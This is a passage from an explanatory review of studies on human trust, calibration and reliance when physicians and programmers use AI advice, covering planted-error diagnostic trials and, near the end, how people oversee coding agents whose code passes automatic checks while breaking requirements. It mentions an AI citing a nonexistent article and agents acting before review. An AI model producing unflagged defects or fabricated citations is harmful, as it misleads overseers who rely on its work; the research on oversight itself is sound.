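The correlation between trust and reliance is hard to interpret. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more also agreed with it more (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation in agreement). But within each of the three groups that saw different explanations, the correlation was negative (−0.17 to −0.35). This can happen when groups differ in both trust and agreement, so the overall correlation is poor evidence that a more trusting person will agree more. A person's general propensity to trust seems to be an even weaker guide. *Adjust for Trust* (2025)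 reports that earlier studies found it did not predict reliance on AI.

A higher trust score is an improvement only if the model deserves the trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her.

Researchers can test whether people's trust is deserved by varying the model's quality. For example, they could randomly assign physicians to a version that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time, with equally fluent text in both. If average trust is 5.6 for the first version and 3.9 for the second, trust depends on quality. If the averages are 5.1 and 5.0, it doesn't, and a high trust score is then very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

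### Scoring confidence

Confidence is easier to check than trust if people state it as a percentage. Researchers group the judgments by stated confidence and calculate the share of each group that was correct. A *calibration curve* plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Points below the line show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

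*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = sum over the groups of (share of all judgments in the group × gap between its average confidence and its accuracy)

Suppose the physician makes 100 judgments. She is 90% sure of 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). She is 60% sure of the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%):

ECE = (0.60 × 0.15) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.11

The error counts gaps in both directions, so one can't tell from 0.11 alone that she was overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. The error also depends on how the researchers group the judgments, because a wide group can mix overconfident and underconfident judgments that cancel out.

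The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose she says 90% on each of ten cases and is right on seven:

(7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) ÷ 10 = 0.25

She could have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. If she had said 70%, she would have done better:

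(7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.7 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Someone who gets seven of ten cases right and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone decide which cases to check because they are all the same. A study therefore also has to report *discrimination*, which is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

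The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here is the same physician with a third way of stating her confidence:

| What she says about ten cases, seven of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
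|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on six cases (all right), 40% on four (one right) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The last row has a worse calibration error than the second, but it is by far the most useful, because a colleague who checks the four cases she doubts will see all three of her mistakes. The Brier score reflects this, since it measures both calibration and discrimination. It also improves when the cases are easier, so Brier scores are comparable only on the same cases.

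Ten cases are too few to judge whether a person's confidence is well calibrated. Someone who is right 90% of the time still has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right out of ten. Many studies ask for confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and these ratings can't be used to check calibration because nobody knows what percentage a 4 stands for. They can show only discrimination, which is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

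### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's confidence with people's estimates of its accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". People did not see these probabilities and based their estimates only on the model's explanation.

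The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78), while people's estimates barely did (0.59 to 0.60). The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes, but the models' explanations conveyed very little of it. People who thought they knew a topic well were not significantly better at judging the answers.

The study's choice of questions may have exaggerated how much people overrated the models. It used questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high even if she understood the chatbot well. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, because the models and the people judged the same questions.

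In a second experiment, each answer came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. These phrases strongly affected people's estimates. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of confidence.

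Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording fits its confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two matched. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers became no more accurate. Few of them knew the subjects, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

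Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can find a better one. A physician often can, by examining the patient's calf or ordering a scan. The simulation also can't show how people would respond to a model whose wording they had learned to rely on over several months.

The third quantity, confidence in the final decision, can fit accuracy less well even as decisions improve. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, people who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence improved in accuracy from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their average confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. Their overconfidence therefore grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

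### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether hedging in ordinary words makes people more careful. In September 2023, the researchers gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For some people, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

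| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, but impersonal ones did not. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI and mostly searched the internet instead. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, but did not change how trustworthy they thought it was (3.86, compared with 3.90 without hedges). A hospital that measured only one of these could conclude either that hedges lower trust or that they have no effect on it, depending on which it measured.

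The hedges appeared at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by making people look things up. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedging raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

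If these figures held elsewhere, random hedging would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. The breakdown is exploratory, so the exact threshold is unreliable. But a model that is usually right should hedge where it is likely to be wrong, and this experiment didn't test that kind of hedging.

Kim and colleagues found that people's accounts of their checking didn't match their behavior. People said they had used the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions but clicked on a link for only about a third. Some may have read only the link titles, as one participant described doing.

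### Doubt about the whole answer or its parts

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in finer detail helps, since a single hedge doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. In the study, 192 people who didn't work in medicine were given eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same text and could click on its links or search the web. Each person was randomly assigned to see no uncertainty scores, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

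| Uncertainty display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words significantly raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, by about 6 points, so people were no better at telling them apart. Scores for the whole answer and for the reasoning steps significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Only about 65% of answers were right, so lower confidence may well have been an improvement, but one can't confirm that from ratings on a 1-to-5 scale.

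The scores for reasoning steps also reduced checking. People with this display clicked on a link for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized "all key information".

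The size of this effect is uncertain. In another analysis in the paper, the same group's link-click rate was only 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with 32% overall. In that analysis, people with the diagram also searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong. They may have checked less but chosen better what to check, although this did not improve their accuracy.

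The three displays differed in how uncertainty was measured as well as in their level of detail. The uncertainty shown for whole answers and reasoning steps came from the model's own statements, while the word scores came from the probability of each word. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, even if the model is certain of the fact. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the different methods as realistic, but using them means the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

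They also did not calibrate the scores, which may have been too high for wrong answers. No display can help people find mistakes if the scores behind it don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Before a hospital tests a display on physicians, it should calculate the AUC of the model's scores on its own cases. An AUC close to 0.5 means the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

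### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures compare confidence with the truth, which may stay unknown in real work. Evaluators can plant clear errors, such as a wrong allergy, so that they know the right answer, but this doesn't help with cases on which good physicians disagree.

One substitute is a panel of experts who judge each case without seeing the model's output, so that its mistakes can't influence them. Researchers often take the majority view as the truth, but this can reward overconfidence. Suppose three of five specialists think a patient has a lung clot and two don't. The physician says there is a 60% chance of a clot, and her colleague says 100%. The alternative is to score each answer against all five votes and take the average:

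| | Score against the majority | Average score against all five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| Colleague, 100% | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

The colleague gets a perfect score when judged against the majority opinion, but the physician does better when judged against all five votes. Using all five votes seems fairer for a case that divided the specialists. Leaving out such cases would make the test too easy, because confidence is hardest to get right in them. Both scoring methods measure whether someone's confidence matches expert opinion, and all five experts could be wrong.

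Researchers can also follow what happens to the patients. A scan, a return to the hospital or a post-mortem may settle the diagnosis, just as a later failure may reveal a bug that a developer had confidently ruled out. But physicians mostly order scans for patients they are worried about. If a physician confidently accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia and sends home a patient who has a clot, nobody may ever look for the clot, and her confidence will seem justified.

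Reviewers can address this by following up a random sample of the cases she accepted, however sure she was. If they examine 100 of 1,000 accepted diagnoses and find 6 wrong, the error rate across all 1,000 is probably between 3% and 12%. They can then compare that rate with the confidence she stated at the time. Treatment complicates this too, because a patient given blood thinners for a suspected clot may recover whether or not there was one.

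Sometimes there is more than one good decision. For the patient with the swollen calf, a panel could rate the options in advance:

| Decision | Panel's score |
|---|---|
| Order an urgent scan of the lungs | 1 |
| Start blood thinners while waiting for a scan | 1 |
| Order a blood test for clots and decide afterwards | 0.5 |
| Prescribe antibiotics and send the patient home | 0 |

The physician's average score over many such cases measures the quality of her decisions and doesn't require each case to have one right answer. To check her confidence, researchers can ask how likely she thinks the panel is to give her decision full marks, then calculate a Brier score as before. They should also separately count the decisions that score zero, because a physician who is often slightly too cautious and one who sends every fifth patient home with a clot could both average 0.8.

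## What have trials with clinicians found?

A trial that only compares clinicians with and without a model can't separate the benefit of the model's correct answers from the harm of its wrong ones. Two trials by the same group of researchers studied the harm directly by planting errors.

### Wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians got unmodified recommendations, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

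Reviewers scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered scores by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

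The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case.

A course in AI literacy doesn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken it.

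Both groups also had the model, so the trial measures the harm of errors and not the net value of assistance. To see why this matters, suppose the physicians would have scored 75% without the model. Sound advice would then have raised their score by about 10 points, to 85%, and flawed advice would have lowered it by about 18, to 57%. The model would do more harm than good if it were wrong more often than this:

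break-even error rate = gain from sound advice ÷ (gain from sound advice + loss from flawed advice)

10 ÷ (10 + 18) = 36%

If the physicians would have scored 80% without the model, the break-even rate would be only 5 ÷ (5 + 23) = 18%. A model that was wrong in a quarter of cases would then lower their average score, whereas in the first situation it would raise it. Finding out which situation these physicians were in would require a third group working without the model.

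Half the cases in the flawed group contained an error, so these physicians may also have been more suspicious than they would be on a ward.

### Warning physicians about doubtful answers

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases for both groups. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light.

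The physicians with cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the first trial. The two trials used different models and different physicians, so their results don't show that the cues undo half of that harm.

A hospital would also want to know whether the physicians did worse on the three cases with sound recommendations. A yellow or red light on a correct diagnosis could talk a physician out of it. The abstract gives only the overall difference, which is compatible with quite different results:

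| | Change on flawed cases | Change on sound cases | Average, half flawed | Average, 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues do no harm | +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Cues cause some doubt | +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

(All the figures except the 7.6 points are invented.)

In the second row, the cues would help in the trial but do harm on a ward where only one recommendation in ten was flawed. The overall score is the same in these rows, so it is still unknown whether scores on the sound cases fell.

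It is also unclear which cue worked. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so by itself it could only raise or lower physicians' trust in general. The traffic light could help them find the errors if the three other models had found them. Those models may be better at spotting a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer than one that ChatGPT made itself, since different models often learn from similar text and may miss the same errors.

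### More trust, for better or worse

A traffic light requires the physician to trust another system's assessment of the answer, whereas sources let her check the answer herself. In a 2026 randomized trial, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested a thorough way of adding sources called atomic fact-checking. The system splits a treatment recommendation into separate claims and links each one to the guideline it comes from. For example, a recommendation to treat pneumonia might become separate claims about the choice of antibiotic, the dose and the length of treatment, each with its own passage to read.

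The trial collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians, or 21 each. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size, Cohen's d (nearly the same as Hedges' g), was 0.94. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average clinician with atomic fact-checking trusted the advice more than about 83% of clinicians given no explanation did. More conventional ways of making the advice transparent had smaller effects (0.25 to 0.50).

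These findings all concern trust. The abstract has no figure for how often clinicians rejected wrong recommendations, so the trial isn't evidence that they got better at rejecting them. If half the recommendations had been wrong, for example, trust could have reached 66.5% because clinicians trusted 95% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones, which would be a success, or because they trusted about two-thirds of both.

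Atomic fact-checking also can't reveal an omission, such as the swollen calf, because it checks only the claims that a recommendation makes.

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes UroBot, a similar tool for urologists that adds references and previews of the source text to each response. Judging by the title, the goal is again to increase trust.

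### What sources do to decisions

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured what physicians did with cited sources. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

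With CORA's advice, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 improved and one got worse. When a physician's first answer was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). Physicians who started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR), and gave it up the other 35%. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent.

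The pattern changes when the decisions are split by what the physicians thought of the citations:

| The physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians followed CORA's answer much more often when a citation seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They had reason to, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But physicians who had the correct answer usually abandoned it once they accepted that a source supported CORA's wrong one.

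An accurate source can support a wrong answer. For example, a guideline that correctly recommends antibiotics for pneumonia can make "give antibiotics" look well founded, but it can't establish whether this patient has pneumonia.

Chanda and colleagues describe an association, and causation may run in both directions. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The researchers told them to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to do that. A cleaner test would randomly assign physicians to see the same wrong answer with or without citations. The 65% also comes from only 23 decisions.

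Physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring CORA's correct advice than by following its wrong advice, although the paper concentrates on the danger of following wrong advice. They failed to adopt CORA's correct answer 61 times (171 − 110) and gave up their own correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. The reported counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about 5 percentage points more than the physicians were with its help. The paper places the physicians in the "appropriate reliance" part of its chart, but they do not pass Schemmer and colleagues' stricter test, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

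This doesn't settle which problem is worse for patients, since accuracy counts every mistake equally.

### A copilot in the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI system with 13 family physicians in Madrid. They had to get the facts by talking to a patient, played by a language model with a voice, whereas the physicians in the trials above read written cases. Each physician held 20 consultations, 260 in all, drawn from 40 difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the AI system showed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider during the conversation. Its only input was the conversation, so it could miss a swollen calf if the physician never asked about the patient's legs.

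The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 62.3% of consultations without the system and 74.6% with it, after adjustment (a difference of 12.3 points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first diagnosis was right in 47.8% without the system and 57% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the system.

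The most useful feature of the study is that the system also ran in the background when physicians couldn't see it. The researchers could therefore count how often physicians reached the same diagnosis as the system without its influence:

| The physician's first diagnosis matched the system's | System hidden | System visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
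| When the system was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the system was wrong, physicians made the same mistake 57% of the time if they could see its output and 40% of the time if they couldn't. The 40% is presumably because the same facts misled both the physicians and the system. The difference of about 17 points is therefore a better estimate of the harm than the 57%, though even that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8 after adjustment).

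The first row shows that seeing the system's suggestions raised physicians' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. The suggestions seem to have influenced the physicians about equally in both cases. If so, their accuracy rose because the system was right more often than it was wrong (in 162 of 260 consultations), and their own judgment added little. The paper reports the counts but doesn't make this comparison, and with so few consultations the true figures could be quite different.

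Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the system helped most in the hardest quarter of cases (+44 points) and did some harm in the easiest quarter (−8 points). These figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without the system tended to miss, and each case had on average only three consultations without the system. If those three physicians erred by chance, the case counted as hard, and any success with the system looked like a benefit. The researchers call these results exploratory for much the same reason.

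The comparison also favored the system because nobody could look anything up. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, where the comparison group had search engines and reference works, GPT-4 made little difference. The physicians in Madrid might have found some of those diagnoses themselves if they could have searched for a puzzling combination of symptoms. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system. The researchers published their data and code, so others can at least check the analysis.

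### The same forty cases, twice in a day

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The study gave 42 orthopedic physicians 40 short descriptions of patients, each with a different rare disease. The physicians first diagnosed all 40 alone. Later that day, they diagnosed them again after reading a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, with a warning that these might be wrong.

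| | Alone | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |

No group diagnosed the cases twice without the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a second look. Li and colleagues mention short-term recall as a possible bias. Its net effect could have been to raise or lower the measured benefit. Physicians who remembered a case had longer to think about it, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. But nobody had told them the right answers, and some may have stuck to a diagnosis because they had already written it down, which would have hidden part of the benefit.

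The dermatology study has the same weakness in principle, but its counts offer a partial check. In 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and no physician corrected the error on the second attempt. All 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right. If a second look alone were enough to correct errors, it would probably have fixed a few of the 44, though these may have been the hardest questions. Most of the orthopedic gain was probably also real.

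The senior physicians gained 25 of the 31 points they would have gained by copying the model, a larger share than the intermediate physicians, who gained 27 of 48. Perhaps the name of a rare disease is easier to recognize as the right answer if one has seen it before. However, the difference in benefit between the two groups was not statistically significant. The model was wrong in only 4 of the 40 cases, so one can tell almost nothing from the overall scores about whether the physicians could catch its mistakes.

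### Looking for copying in real clinics

Researchers can't ethically plant errors that might reach real patients' treatment, so they have to look for blind acceptance in other ways. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used one such method at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with their history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists and randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA by themselves, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

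Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used PreA alone (3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41). Physicians also rated PreA's reports more useful for coordinating care than the reports for patients without PreA (3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73). The second comparison is a weak test, because the other reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

To check whether physicians were simply adopting what the chatbot wrote, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to distinguish the notes of physicians who had seen a PreA report from those of physicians who hadn't. It did little better than guessing (F1 score 0.57, p = 0.81). They also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

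The similarity of the notes is reasonable evidence that physicians didn't paste whole paragraphs from the reports into them, since a decent classifier would probably have detected that. But a physician can accept a diagnosis without copying any text. Suppose half of 100 patients have pneumonia and half have bronchitis, and PreA gets the proportions right but mixes up ten patients from each group. A physician who accepted every suggestion would make 20 wrong diagnoses but still write "pneumonia" 50 times and "bronchitis" 50 times, just as a careful colleague would, so their notes would look the same.

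The classifier could also have failed because the reports had hardly any influence, or because it was too weak to detect a modest influence. The result alone can't distinguish these explanations from independent judgment.

A separate, more worrying comparison found that the reports agreed with the physicians' notes on 66% of histories, 67% of diagnoses and 71% of test orders, and disagreed on only 3% to 6%. The notes were blank in the remaining cases, so when physicians wrote something down, it matched the report at least 92% of the time. This may be because the chatbot was very good or because the physicians went along with it.

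The Madrid study suggests a way to find out whether PreA's reports change physicians' decisions. The hospital could have some patients talk to PreA but withhold the reports from their physicians. If the physicians' notes agreed with the withheld reports 90% of the time, the reports would mostly match what physicians conclude on their own. If they agreed only 70% of the time, the reports would be changing many decisions when physicians do see them, and independent experts could check whether those changes were improvements.

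### What physicians read

The specialists in western China spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report, which is long enough to take in a suggested diagnosis but not to check it against a substantial history. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions and 56 valued how efficiently it collected and recorded the history. Both are helpful in a three-minute consultation, but a suggested diagnosis gives the physician a ready-made view rather than helping her form her own, as the history can.

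Physicians may also read a disclosure about a system's quality without taking in much of it. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a machine-learning model (not a language model). The physicians also saw information about how well the model had been tested. After reading it, they rated the model as more reliable, but most couldn't describe the tests. They seem to have been reassured simply because the information was there. A benchmark score next to a language model's diagnosis might well reassure physicians in the same way.

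Hussain asked physicians what they had understood, which few studies in this group did. The two planted-error trials came fairly close to measuring understanding, because their graders also scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis, but a physician can copy good reasoning from the model along with its answer. The table compares each study's measures with the three goals: understanding, lower effort, and acceptance and confidence that fit the quality of the advice.

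| Study | Design | Participants | Main outcome | Which goal it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Randomized: sound advice or planted errors | 44 physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score | Acceptance, but only the harm of wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Randomized: cues or no cues, with planted errors in both groups | 72 physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score | Acceptance, with right and wrong advice combined |
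| Adams and colleagues | Randomized: different kinds of explanation | 356 clinicians | Trust ratings | None, since more trust may or may not be deserved |
| Chanda and colleagues | Two-step | 46 physicians | Accuracy, RAIR and RSR | Acceptance of both right and wrong advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Randomized by case, simulated patients | 13 physicians | At least one right diagnosis out of three | Acceptance, and time as a rough guide to effort |
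| Li and colleagues | Same cases before and after advice | 42 physicians | Accuracy | None directly, apart from ratings of trust and workload |
| Tao and colleagues | Randomized, real patients | 111 specialists, 2,069 patients | Consultation time and ratings | Effort, through time and ratings; acceptance only indirectly |
| Hussain | Invented cases with information about the model's quality | Physicians | Perceived reliability and understanding of the tests | Understanding of the model, not of the patient |

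## What have studies of people supervising AI agents found?

The clinicians in those trials mostly judged diagnoses, answers or notes that they could read in full. An AI agent produces finished work, such as a new feature for a program, and a trace of its steps. Overseers rarely have time to check all of it, so they have to decide what to inspect as well as whether to accept the result.

Suppose an agent changes 2,000 lines of code, one of which contains a serious bug. A developer has time to read 400 lines closely, and she notices 80% of the bugs she reads. If she picks the lines at random:

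chance of catching the bug = chance of reading the faulty line × chance of noticing the bug there

0.20 × 0.80 = 16%

Reading those 400 lines more carefully could raise this to 20% at most. Choosing the right 400 lines would raise it to 80%.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

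*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's mistakes by reviewing its outputs, and that they need to supervise it while it works. A later review can come too late, for example if the agent has already paid for the wrong tickets. But the main experiments on coding and web-browsing agents tested checks made after the agent had finished, so they don't show whether earlier supervision works better.

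*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either theory or controlled studies of artificial tasks with indirect measures. The coding and browsing experiments also use artificial tasks, but they record whether people found the errors.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work. Others didn't realize they had stopped until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

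The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up a member's charges and refunds. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

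Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. The paper separates three kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How well people think they checked | Ratings of their confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
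| Behavioral | What they did to check | Logs of reading code, rereading requirements, running tests and questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether the checking worked | Whether they fixed the planted defect |

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the experiment).

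### Where the checking went wrong

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person's checking got on the silent defects:

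| How far the checking got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a log of their activity would have looked reassuring. Most of the failures came from what they chose to check. Of the 28 fixes, 26 came from testing a relevant requirement, seeing the defect in the result and correcting it:

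share fixed this way = (relevant test) × (test reveals the defect) × (person recognizes it) × (person fixes it)

40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 56% × 88% × 86% × 87% = 37%

The first step is clearly the weakest. If everyone had run a relevant test and the later steps had gone equally well, people would have fixed 65% of the defects. If they had recognized every defect that their tests revealed, but had chosen their tests no better, the figure would have been only 43%. (The 65% is probably too hopeful, since people who chose good tests may also have been better programmers.)

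One participant described running the tests and checks: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work, but only if the person knows what the tests cover.

Effective oversight is defined strictly here, since it excludes four tasks in which people saw the defect but failed to repair it. A reviewer who can send code back to its author only has to see the defect, and by that standard people succeeded in 32 of 71 tasks (45%).

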